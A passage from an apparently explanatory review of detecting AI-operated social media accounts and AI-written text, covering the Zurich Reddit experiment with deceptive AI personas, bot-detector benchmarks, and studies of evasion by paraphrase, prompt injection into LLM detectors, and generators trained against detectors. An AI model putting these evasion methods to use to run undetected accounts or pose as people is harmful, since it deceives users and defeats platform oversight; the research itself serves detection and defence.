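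The team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of AI-written replies. For the first, the models received only the post. For the second, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's past posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted, so the accounts were only partly automated, and a model's refusal message was unlikely to appear.

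The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The team analysed 478 of these after excluding posts that were later deleted. The replies earned deltas 17%, 18% and 9% of the time, respectively, compared with 3% for human comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 AI comments in total.

The accounts also gained more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, from unpaid votes by real users who liked what the models wrote.

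#### Which accounts Reddit caught

The team had started with 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The other 13 together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that received about 7,000. All 13 were still active when the moderators told the forum about the experiment.

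Reddit banned 62% of the accounts early on and apparently none of the rest in the following months. It is unclear what triggered the bans. New accounts that post frequently resemble ordinary spam accounts, so Reddit may have banned them without detecting the use of AI.

Reddit also seems to have missed the connection between the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company did not know about the experiment until after it had ended. By contrast, outsiders identified the fox8 group even though Botometer had flagged almost none of its members.

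#### How the experiment came to light

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, as a disclosure step in the study their university had approved. The moderators complained to the university and informed the forum's members in late April. Their post, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), describes accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results. Reddit suspended the remaining accounts, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

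According to the abstract, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. The forum's rules appear to discourage such accusations, which weakens this as evidence that nobody was suspicious. In their announcement, the moderators had to reassure members that Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts. Some readers may have been suspicious and said nothing, or reported a comment privately.

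### What Reddit changed afterwards

In May 2025, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the company would need to know whether its users were human. Social Media Today reported that outside services would confirm this without telling Reddit their names. Huffman also cited new regulations, so the experiment was not the only possible reason.

Reddit set out more detailed rules in March 2026. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) explains that permitted bots now get an "App" label, while an account that behaves suspiciously may have to prove that a person is behind it. The first methods of proof were Face ID and passkeys, which require someone to unlock a device, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. It also plans to make suspected bots easier to report and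 to consider comments in which users call an account a bot.

These checks give Reddit an option between banning an account and ignoring it, and they raise costs for anyone who runs thousands of accounts unattended.

But they might not have stopped the Zurich team. A researcher was already reviewing every comment and could presumably have unlocked a device for each of the 13 accounts. A passkey shows that a person was probably present, but it can't show that different accounts belong to different people. Reddit has also chosen not to restrict people's AI-assisted writing site-wide, though individual forums can. PPC Land reports that some users feared having to hand over biometric data if they were wrongly flagged. Users could also abuse the reporting system by reporting people they disagree with as bots.

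By July 2026, Reddit was using AI to look for bots from the moment someone created an account, according to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026). It was also cancelling almost 2 million suspicious votes a day. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, adds that it was stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. In March, Reddit had said it removed an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day. These figures cover only what Reddit caught, so they don't measure how much it missed.

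### When only careless accounts have labels

Reddit could retrain its detector on the Zurich accounts, and researchers have already trained detectors on fox8. But retraining works well only if the labelled accounts resemble those that nobody has found. The 2004 game assumes clean labels. In practice, a detector learns from the malicious accounts that someone has managed to label:

P(x | malicious, labelled) = P(x | malicious) × P(labelled | x, malicious) / P(labelled | malicious)

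The two distributions are the same only if an account's features don't affect whether anyone labels it. If people are more likely to label careless accounts, the detector will learn to recognise carelessness.

For example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 accounts are AI-operated, with careless operators running 200 of those and careful operators running the other 800. Dense mutual following appears in 90% of the careless operators' accounts, 20% of the careful operators' accounts and 2% of real people's accounts. Researchers label 100 of the careless operators' accounts as AI-operated and treat all the other accounts as human. The table shows how a detector that flags dense mutual following would perform.

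| Result | According to the labels | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| AI-operated accounts caught | 90 of 100 | 340 of 1,000 |
| People wrongly flagged | 430 of 9,900 | 180 of 9,000 |

The detector catches 34% of AI-operated accounts, although it appears to catch 90%. It also appears to flag too many people, because 250 of its supposed false positives are AI-operated accounts that nobody has labelled. Retraining would treat those 250 as mistakes and cause the detector to miss similar accounts.

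The fox8 data have the first of these problems. Yang and Menczer's comparison group was the 7,972 accounts that had posted the telltale phrase but were not in the botnet. Adding the 1,140 fox8 accounts gives exactly the 9,112 that the search found, so every known member of fox8 had posted the phrase. Any other accounts run by the same operator that never posted it are missing from the data.

The data also leave out other operators. In the hand-checked sample, 24% of the accounts looked like bots, which would mean about 2,200 bots among all the accounts that posted the phrase. Only about half of these belonged to fox8. Yang and Menczer called the botnet "likely the tip of the iceberg" because other operators might be less careless. They also expected future bots to stop posting refusals, which would remove this source of labels.

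The human half of the data avoids the second problem, because the tweets date from years before ChatGPT and few, if any, of the accounts can have been AI-operated in the modern sense. But the bots and the people then come from different periods, so a detector can separate them partly by learning what changed on Twitter in between.

### Accuracy on a known botnet

This difference in dates could help explain why the detector TRACE-Bot reached 98.5% accuracy on the fox8 data. Wang and colleagues removed each type of data in turn. Profile data alone, such as names, descriptions, follower counts and settings, gave the same accuracy as the full system, while scores from the AI-text detectors alone gave only 82%. On this botnet, at least, the features meant to detect AI writing did not improve accuracy over profile data alone.

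Wang and colleagues examine one fox8 account that TRACE-Bot identified with 99.5% confidence. Its profile mentioned "Web3" and "SBF" (the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried), a mixture of fashionable terms that they treat as typical of a bot that uses a language model. However, the human accounts come from datasets compiled around 2019 or earlier, when people had much less reason to mention either term. The terms may show only that the profile was recent and about cryptocurrency.

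Splitting the data at random also makes the test easier, because TRACE-Bot only has to recognise accounts from an operator whose other accounts were in its training data. It seems to need few examples for this, since its F1 score was still 0.90 with a tenth of the training labels.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on BotSim-24, a dataset of simulated AI-operated accounts and real users. They trained and tested the detectors separately on each dataset. The table compares TRACE-Bot with three detectors based on graph networks (CACL, BotRGCN and SEBot) and one based on a language model (LMBot).

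| Detector | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Bot | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| CACL | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| BotRGCN, best version on fox8 | 97.4% | 65.5% |
| SEBot | 93.4% | 60.0% |
| LMBot | 89.7% | 48.5% |

Three of the five did far worse on BotSim-24, even though they were trained on examples from it. High accuracy on one botnet is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on another. TRACE-Bot stayed accurate, but on this dataset profile data alone did better than the full system, with 99.0% accuracy. The bots' profiles may contain patterns from the simulation that would not appear on real accounts.

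The comparison left out two newer detectors designed for AI-operated accounts, LLM-BotGuard (2025) and BotDMM (2026). Wang and colleagues also did not train TRACE-Bot on one dataset and test it on the other, which would have been closer to detecting a new operator's accounts. They acknowledge that it may not work as well on other platforms or in other languages.

A field test would also need a random sample of current accounts, like the one on which OpenAI's classifier did badly. Researchers could check the flagged accounts by hand to estimate how many flags are right, though some cases would remain uncertain. Estimating how many AI-operated accounts a detector misses is much harder, because nobody knows how many there are.

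The Zurich experiment is a rare exception because its researchers knew they had started 34 accounts, so they could calculate that Reddit had caught 62% of them in the first two weeks. With so few accounts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 45% to 76%. A platform could get a better estimate by planting its own test accounts, which it could remove before they deceived many people. But it would learn only how well it detects the kinds of accounts it had thought to create.

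## Laboratory tests: bot detectors against posts rewritten by AI

It is unclear whether the operators of fox8 and the Reddit accounts ever reacted to a detector. In a laboratory test, a researcher plays the operator and deliberately changes accounts to beat a particular detector. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) dates the first papers of this kind to 2018 and 2019, about 15 years after Dalvi and colleagues did the same for spam. Before 2018, researchers mostly built new bot detectors after a new kind of bot appeared.

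### Evolving bots that act like people

Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, tried to breed bots that would escape a detector some of them had built earlier. Like TRACE-Bot, the detector writes each account's tweets, replies and retweets as a string of letters. It then looks for long stretches that several accounts share, as "Massachusetts" and "parachute" share "achu". For every number k, it finds the longest stretch that at least k accounts in a group have in common. The curve of these lengths against k shows how alike the accounts' behaviour is.

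The team produced the bots with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It started with 30 identical groups of artificial accounts, each with a history of 2,000 actions. In every generation, the program altered a few actions at random, spliced histories together and kept the results that brought a group's curve closer to the curve for 3,474 real people. After 20,000 generations, the area under the bots' curve was within 3% of the area for people.

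The detector had caught 86% of ordinary bots, but it caught only 21% of the evolved ones, and its F1 score fell from 0.923 to 0.298. The 2004 model predicts this collapse. A second detector, which relied on the content of posts, did not get worse, but it was already weak, with an F1 of 0.435, and the algorithm had changed only the sequence of actions.

The evolved bots could still be distinguished from people because they used all three actions about equally often, whereas people favour some over others. Cresci and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 when every action is equally common and 0 when an account uses only one. It averaged 0.8 for people and almost 1 for the bots. The detector did not measure this difference, so correcting it would not have helped the bots evade detection, which fits the second prediction. Cresci and colleagues proposed adding entropy to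 the detector but did not test the change. An operator could presumably respond by adding entropy to the algorithm's target and running it again.

### Language models as detectors and as disguise

In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) used language models both to detect bots and to help bots evade detection. Their detector queried a model separately about an account's profile, posts and connections, then took a majority vote of the answers. After training on 1,000 labelled accounts, a version based on ChatGPT reached an F1 of 0.915 on TwiBot-20, a standard collection of labelled Twitter accounts, where the best older detector scored 0.891. On the larger TwiBot-22, the figures were 0.792 and 0.726.

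A language model disguised bots by either rewriting their posts or suggesting which accounts they should follow and unfollow. Feng and colleagues report that these changes reduced the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. The largest drop came from changing whom the bots followed, which lowered the F1 score of BotRGCN, a graph network, from 0.766 to 0.539. Rewriting the posts lowered BotRGCN's accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, from 73.7% to 70.2%.

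This result qualifies the idea that network features are hard to fake. The features that Yang and colleagues rated highly depend largely on what other people do, but an operator can edit an account's own follow list at will. However, bots get attention by following people, and the experiment did not count the loss of that attention as a drawback.

Rewriting did more harm to a detector that relied on text. The paper calls this detector BotPercent, but its starting scores match those of another detector, RoBERTa. Its accuracy was 75.5% on the original posts. The table shows how far accuracy fell when the language model only rewrote the posts to look genuine, and when it could also revise them using scores from a separate bot classifier.

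| Language model that rewrote the posts | Accuracy after plain rewriting | Accuracy after guided rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 71.6% | 65.0% |
| ChatGPT | 68.0% | 64.9% |

Guidance helped in both cases, as the theory predicts. This guidance resembles the test messages in Lowd and Meek's study, except that the classifier here returned a score instead of a yes or no, and stood in for the detector under attack.

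The ensemble of language models lost only 2.3% of its accuracy on average. This may be due more to the evidence the models had than to their judgement, since Feng and colleagues left profile data such as account age and follower counts unchanged. The disguises also raised the language models' calibration error, the average gap between the probability a detector reports and how often it is right, by 28.4%. This would make the threshold less reliable for a platform that bans accounts only above a certain probability.

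Katyal found a similar contrast with much cruder rewriting, which adjusted links, hashtags, mentions, capitals and punctuation to look more like human posts. The AUC of a classifier that used only text fell from 0.842 to 0.785. When Katyal moved the measured text features directly towards typical human values, the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier that used only account history was unaffected both times because none of its features came from the posts.

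### Two thousand accounts and three small models

*Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) tested three small open language models as detectors on 1,000 bots and 1,000 people from TwiBot-20. The models had no special training. They read each account's profile and posts and labelled it human or bot. Llama caught 99% of the bots but also flagged 18% of the people. Gemma caught 87% and flagged 8%. Mistral labelled almost every account human and caught fewer than 5% of the bots, so its results are of little use for studying evasion.

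The largest reduction in accuracy the paper reports, 48%, came from prompt injection, in which a bot's posts include text that the language model treats as an instruction instead of as evidence. Across three types of injection, Gemma's accuracy fell from 89% to an average of 47%. Accuracy understates the effect because half the accounts belonged to people, whom the attack did not affect, so a detector could miss every bot and still be right nearly half the time. After injection, Gemma caught between 0.1% and 2.1% of the bots, and Llama caught between 2% and 31%.

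Injection resembles padding a spam message in that the bot keeps its old posts and adds a little text, which takes far less work than rewriting its history. But the padding in the 2004 experiments worked because the added words were typical of legitimate mail, while injected text doesn't have to be typical of anyone's writing. It exploits how a language model processes text, whereas a naive Bayes classifier would only count the words.

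Rewriting was less destructive. The next table gives the share of bots that each detector caught, averaged over rewrites by all three models.

| Type of rewriting | Caught by Gemma | Caught by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 99% |
| Plain | 34% | 77% |
| Imitating example posts | 36% | 91% |
| Guided by topic and sentiment | 22% | 78% |
| Guided by a classifier | 22% | 88% |

Both forms of guidance beat plain rewriting against Gemma, but neither did on average against Llama. Even so, the most effective single attack on Llama used guidance by topic and sentiment, and cut the share caught to 65%. The most likely explanation for the weaker average results is that the guidance targeted the wrong features. Unlike the operator in the 2004 game, the simulated operator did not know the detector's weights. It relied on general ideas about how bots write or on another classifier's output, and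 either could differ from the features Llama used.

Neither study fully tests the second prediction, because the researchers decided in advance which features to change. The theory also predicts that a well-informed operator will save money by making fewer changes, but the researchers didn't count the changes. Rewriting does seem cheap, since Orenstein and Birman ran all their experiments, including rewriting almost 200,000 tweets, on one Apple computer without a separate graphics processor.

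Some of the measured losses may not have been caused by the attacks. When Orenstein and Birman repeated the original test about six months later, with no disguises, Llama caught 84% of the bots, down from 99%, and Gemma caught 65%, down from 87%. They suggest that model updates may be responsible. The share of people wrongly flagged as bots also varied between the rewriting tests, even though the attacks targeted only bots, so the detectors may already have been changing during the experiment.

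### A defence that combines several models

Orenstein and Birman then built a defence called LSABRE. Several language models first vote on whether somebody has tampered with an account's text. If the vote is yes, the system adds warnings and guidance to the question before the detector classifies the account. Otherwise, the detector classifies the account as usual.

| Situation | Bots caught | People wrongly flagged |
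|---|---|---|
| No attack, average of Llama and Gemma | 93% | 13% |
| After rewriting, average of Llama and Gemma | 56% | 11% |
| With LSABRE | 86% | 13% |

The defence recovers most of the loss, but comparing it with the average of the two detectors slightly overstates its benefit. Llama alone caught 77% of the bots after plain rewriting, so the gain over the better detector is much smaller. The paper describes the attacks as "strong" and "adaptive", yet Orenstein and Birman tested their defences only against plain rewriting, not the guided kinds. No simulated operator tried to beat LSABRE itself, so the defender moved last, as in the 2004 experiments.

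False positives are a more serious obstacle to using the system. It wrongly flagged 13% of people, a rate Orenstein and Birman call low, in a test with as many bots as people. If 10% of accounts were bots, about 42% of its flags would be right. If 1% were, only about 6% would be right: among 10,000 accounts, it would flag 86 of the 100 bots and about 1,290 people. A platform could use such a system to choose accounts for closer inspection, but not to ban them. The detectors flagged about as many people before any attack, so the defence did not create this problem.

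#### Does it model the operator?

LSABRE accounts for an adversary in a loose sense, because it checks whether the text is a disguise. It does not estimate what a disguise costs or which original account could have produced the observed one. It also benefits from having voters that use different models and questions. Orenstein and Birman did not test a similar ensemble without the warnings, so how much each part contributes is uncertain.

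In tests of individual warnings, telling Llama that bots might have rewritten their posts raised the share of bots it caught from 77% to 95%. It also raised the share of people Llama flagged as bots from 15% to 36%, and overall accuracy fell. A warning that also described typical signs of manipulation worked better, with 92% of bots caught and 21% of people flagged. With that same warning, however, Gemma caught only 18% of the disguised bots, compared with 34% without help.

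The fourth prediction therefore has limited support. Accounting for disguise can help a detector that has information about what disguises look like, but a general instruction to be suspicious mostly moves the classification threshold.

### Training the bot and the detector together

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model and a bot detector against each other to make the model imitate social media users realistically. The model, EvoBot, first learned from tweets by real people. Then, in each of four rounds, it learned to favour the kind of tweets that the detector rated as more human. The detector, a graph network that used profiles and connections as well as tweets, trained in turn on EvoBot's latest output.

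The detector's F1 score against the EvoBot version from the same round fell from 0.851 at the start to 0.792, 0.652, 0.558 and finally 0.550. The scores, averaged over 12 Twitter communities, level off and show no sign of the alternation that Dalvi and colleagues saw. A repeat with a newer version of Llama followed a similar trend.

One probable reason is that the detector, unlike the models in the 2004 simulation, retained information from earlier rounds. Kong and colleagues averaged the newest classifier with all its predecessors, so returning to an old habit would still count against EvoBot. On the original data, this average reached an F1 of 0.561, compared with 0.457 for the newest classifier alone. They did not report whether the contest would have cycled without the averaging.

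Individual habits changed less steadily than the overall score. The share of EvoBot's tweets with hashtags fell from 30% to 5% over the first three rounds, then rose to 15% in the fourth. This could be the start of a cycle, but one reversal in four rounds is weak evidence.

Kong and colleagues also proved that, under ideal conditions, the best outcome for the training procedure as a whole is a bot that writes exactly as people with the same characteristics do. If half the posts come from such a bot, Bayes' rule gives every post a 50% chance of being human, and the detector can only guess. EvoBot did not reach this outcome. In a blind test, five human judges took 62% of its tweets for human, compared with 73% of the tweets that people had written. The final detector flagged 35% of EvoBot's tweets and 13% of people's.

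EvoBot was also easy to spot at first. A detector trained only on the original data had an F1 of 0.424 on the Twitter bots in that data and 0.393 on EvoBot after four rounds of training, so the final EvoBot was only slightly harder for that detector to catch than the existing bots.

Training against EvoBot improved the detector. Its F1 against EvoBot's final version was 0.550, compared with 0.393 for the detector that had never seen EvoBot's output. As in Li and Vorobeychik's method, the retraining used examples from a simulated operator. Little of the improvement carried over to other data. On TwiBot-20, accuracy rose from 50% to 53%, which is still close to guessing.

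### Costs, persuasion and bans

These experiments mostly leave out the money and effort that disguise takes. EvoBot and the genetic algorithm, for example, keep adapting until they run out of rounds. The experiments therefore cannot test the third prediction, and they probably exaggerate how much disguise a real operator would use.

These tests also give little evidence about whether a disguised account would still be worth running. The evolved bots had no message to spread. Katyal's rewriting removed links, which many spammers use to make money. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the bots' posts before and after rewriting, and it judged that they generally kept their content. But a post can keep its content and become less persuasive, and nobody tested the two versions on readers.

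Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee (2021), in *Socialbots on Fire*, came closer to an operator's real problem. They trained a simulated bot to maximise

people its followers could reach × (1 + time before detection)

A bot that constantly approached strangers would gain followers sooner but risk an early ban, while one that did nothing suspicious might last but would reach few people. One part of the program chose the type of each action, and another chose whom to approach. Popular users took more effort to win over. After every few actions, a detector with an F1 of about 0.9 examined the bot's record of tweets, replies, retweets and mentions. If the detector flagged the bot, the bot lost its account and all its followers.

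In tests on real networks, the trained bot achieved up to 18% more influence than the alternatives and was up to 40% better at avoiding detection. So a bot can learn to balance reach against the risk of detection without seeing how the detector works internally. The simulation left out the content of the posts and covered one bot at a time. Le and colleagues note that in practice a ban can also expose the operator's other accounts, which would make caution more valuable.

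Most of the tests also leave out changes to features other than text. Katyal argues that detectors should rely mainly on account history, because a language model cannot rewrite it, but acknowledges that operators can buy aged accounts or build them up slowly. The account-history classifier also uses some features that are easier to change than an account's history, such as a missing profile picture or a username full of digits. Verification was among the most informative features. In the data, 46% of the people had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. Those accounts date from before Twitter sold verification to any subscriber, and an operator can now buy the badge.

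## Detectors of AI-written text under paraphrase and targeted training

In the laboratory tests, rewriting posts weakened detectors that relied on wording more than those that used an account's history. An AI-text detector labels a text as AI-written or human from its wording alone. Several studies have trained language models to fool such detectors, a situation close to the operator's in the 2004 game.

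### How text detectors work

Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of AI and human text. Naive Bayes learns in the same way, but most of these detectors now use neural networks. They tend to do worse on text from models whose output was not in their training data.

Other detectors measure likelihood and need few or no labelled examples. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a probable next word, so its text is usually more predictable to a similar model than a person's text is. DetectGPT (2023) also rewords a passage slightly and measures how its probability changes. Rewording tends to make AI text less probable but has no consistent effect on human text. Binoculars (2024) compares the predictions of two language models, so it doesn't need access to the one that wrote the text.

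A watermark is a pattern that a model's provider deliberately adds to the model's text. In a common design, the model favours words from a list that changes with the preceding words. Readers don't notice, but a detector that can reconstruct the lists counts how often the text uses words from them. This works only on text from a watermarked model, and an operator can choose a model without a watermark.

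### Accuracy on unaltered text

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, a shared test made from the output of 11 language models on subjects from news to recipes. They set the detectors to flag 5% of human texts where possible, and at that setting GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 66.5% of the unaltered AI texts. In the more recent leaderboard results in *MELD* (2026), GPTZero catches 98.4% at the same false positive rate. The best detectors catch more than 99% even when they flag only 1% of human texts.

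This is a large improvement, but the 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have had two years to tune their detectors to the test. Dugan and colleagues expected such tuning to inflate the scores. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own detector, which reached an F1 of 0.97 on another benchmark. Combining several classifiers made the detector more robust, but its accuracy still depended on the dataset.

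Jabarian and Imas (2025) independently compared detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* and found that only Pangram, a commercial tool, could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. According to BFI, the University of Chicago institute that published the study, open-source tools flagged up to 78% of human text as AI-written. The passages ranged from under 50 words to about 1,000, and Chicago Booth, the university's business school, notes that shorter ones tend to be harder to classify.

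Most social media posts fall at the short end of that range. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) tested detectors on single posts. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.67 on the study's own data and 0.55 on tweets from the fox8 dataset, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The best trained classifier scored 0.96 on the study's own data but 0.72 on fox8.

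Short posts can still be easy to detect if the model writes in its default style. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) had GPT-4o write tweets on controversial topics such as abortion and Brexit. GPTZero correctly classified 94.5% of a set made up equally of these tweets and human ones. GPT-4o's tweets were longer than people's and contained far more emojis.

### Paraphrase and other small changes

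The early evidence on evasion concerns models and detectors that are now out of date. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) that a second language model had paraphrased. With the false positive rate fixed at 1%, paraphrasing reduced the share of GPT-2 passages that DetectGPT caught from 70.3% to 4.6%. The share caught by a watermark detector fell from 100% to 57.2%. But RankGen, another detector, caught more after paraphrasing, rising from 13.5% to 28.5%, so paraphrasing that evades one detector can make text easier for another to catch.

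Paraphrasing the same text several times reduced detection more. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used this method to lower a watermark detector's detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7%, again with 1% false positives. Human raters judged that about 70% of these paraphrases preserved the content well. An operator who has to convey an exact message might therefore discard some of them, while one who only needs plausible chatter could use nearly all of them.

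RAID tested detectors against 11 kinds of alteration, simulating an adversary who knew nothing about the detectors. The table shows the share of AI texts that four of the detectors each caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Some words replaced by synonyms | Some letters replaced by look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 9.3% |
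| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% | 37.7% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 59.3% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 66.2% |

No alteration worked against every detector, so an operator who doesn't know which detector a platform runs may make a change that has no effect or makes the text easier to detect. RADAR's developers trained it against a paraphrasing model, and its accuracy fell less under its worst alteration than Originality's or Binoculars' did under theirs. It was also less accurate than either on unaltered text. These results are consistent with the fourth prediction, although GPTZero was just as stable and its training methods are not public.

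The newest RAID leaderboard results include the altered texts, and the best detectors still catch more than 98% of AI-written texts at a 1% false positive rate. Developers have largely learned to handle RAID's published alterations, which have not changed since 2024. Retrained spam filters recovered in a similar way when the spammer kept using the same word list.

Some of the largest detector failures in RAID were on text that no one had disguised. Binoculars detected every news article that GPT-4 wrote at one setting, but only 0.1% of those that another model wrote at a setting that discourages repetition. People use such settings because the text reads better, so a detector can fail this badly even when no one is trying to evade it.

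### Training the generator

An operator can also train the language model itself to evade detection, so its text needs no separate step to disguise it. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to favour text that a particular detector scored as human. Training against an OpenAI classifier took under a day and lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.84 to 0.63, with little loss of text quality.

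They measured quality by perplexity, which is high when a model finds ordinary text hard to predict, and it rose from 8.7 to 9.0. When they allowed a larger loss of quality, the AUC fell to 0.30, meaning that the classifier usually rated AI text as more human than text by people. With almost no limit on how far the model could drift, it evaded a commercial detector almost completely but wrote nonsense. Because stronger evasion lowers quality, the operator has a reason to stop once the text passes.

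Training a model to evade one detector helped it evade some others, but not all. The model trained against OpenAI's classifier also reduced Originality's AUC from 0.99 to 0.69, but GPTZero's rose slightly. Nicks and colleagues note that Originality is a similar kind of classifier to OpenAI's. A model trained against a simple likelihood detector cut that detector's AUC from 0.69 to 0.32 but did not affect OpenAI's classifier. This is good evidence for the second prediction, because the training changed the features that the target detector measured and left other signs of AI writing in place.

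More recent studies found similar weaknesses. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) found that training models to change their writing style lowered detectors' performance by 5 to 35 percentage points on average. A classifier called Mage caught 99% of AI text at a 5% false positive rate before this training and less than 20% afterwards.

Dawkins and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 2,000 ordinary tweets, without targeting a detector, because they assumed that anyone running an influence campaign would want realistic posts. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements on sets of tweets, half written by people and half by the model.

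| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o trained on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Classifier trained on the same model's output | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The training removed most of the differences in emojis, length and grammar. It overcorrected for hashtags, taking the model from using them more than people do to using them less.

In the 2004 game by Dalvi and colleagues, every change costs the operator something, and the spammer pays for each message. Here, the change that fooled the detector also benefited the operator by making the posts more convincing to readers. Dawkins and colleagues spent between 3 cents and $26 to train each model, which could then write any number of tweets. When the operator pays only once, the cost per post becomes negligible, so the operator can go much further to evade detection before the cost outweighs the gain.

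Retraining the detector helped only if it had examples from the model whose tweets it was meant to detect. Classifiers that had learned from the original models' tweets were right 50% to 56% of the time on tweets from the trained versions. Accuracy also suffered when a classifier learned from a closely related model. For one small Llama model, a classifier was 86.4% accurate when it learned from that model's own output, and 78.2% when it learned from the output of a version trained on more tweets from the same collection. A platform that catches one operator's accounts may therefore learn little about how to catch another's.

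### A style that is costly to change

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, argue that these disguises leave stylistic traces of AI writing. They tested a detector called StyleDetect, which compares a new text with 100 examples of AI writing, using a neural network trained to recognise whether the same person wrote two texts on different subjects. The table shows AUCs for Reddit comments. The first three rows come from one experiment and the last three from another.

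| Disguise | FastDetectGPT (likelihood) | Binoculars (likelihood) | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Generator trained against FastDetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Generator trained against StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Rewriting in another style | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The second row could simply mean that the operator ignored a feature the target did not measure. The third row is more informative, because training directly against StyleDetect hardly lowered its score. Rewriting in another style lowered it but made the text easier for the likelihood detectors to catch. In the theory's terms, this kind of style was a feature that the usual methods could not change without an unacceptable tradeoff.

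In the first experiment, StyleDetect had an advantage because its 100 examples came from the original versions of the models being tested. But a second detector that used the same examples and compared meaning instead of style scored only 0.67. Rivera Soto and colleagues also report that StyleDetect stayed robust when its examples came from other models.

The researchers attribute the result to the variety of human writing, since a model can learn to avoid habits typical of AI without acquiring those of any real person. So they built a system that rewrites AI text to imitate a particular author, using 16 samples of that author's work, while also avoiding detection. When the detectors were given a single comment, the system evaded all nine tested, including StyleDetect.

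The system needed samples of real people's writing and took 5.6 seconds per text on one graphics card, ten times as long as a generator trained against a detector. At that speed, one card would need about six and a half days to rewrite 100,000 posts. This would slow down an operator trying to flood a platform, but would barely affect one running a few dozen careful accounts.

The generated text also became easier to detect as the detectors were given more of it. Five Reddit comments were enough to detect the generator trained against FastDetectGPT, while the imitations went undetected in samples of up to 50 comments. With blog posts, which differed more from the system's training data, five were enough to detect the imitations too.

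### A limit on every text detector

Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit on how well any detector that judges a single text by its wording can do against a given disguise. Dalvi and colleagues had not addressed this question.

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI text and human text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are identically distributed and 1 if they never overlap.

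The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The share of AI text it catches therefore cannot exceed its false positive rate by more than TV:

share of AI text caught ≤ false positive rate + TV

Averaging the highest possible catch over all false positive rates gives a limit on the AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUC cannot exceed 0.68. A platform that accepted only 1% false positives could catch at most 21% of AI posts with any detector, including an adversary-aware one.

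The formula does not give the value of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that TV shrank as GPT-2 models grew, but they had to simplify the text drastically to measure it. A detector's accuracy can set a minimum for TV, because no detector can be right more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time on an equal mix of AI and human texts. The classifier that correctly labeled 71.6% of tweets in the study by Dawkins and colleagues therefore implies a TV of at least 0.43, which would permit an AUC of 0.84. GPTZero did no better than guessing on the same tweets, but since the other classifier succeeded, GPTZero's failure was not evidence that detection had become impossible.

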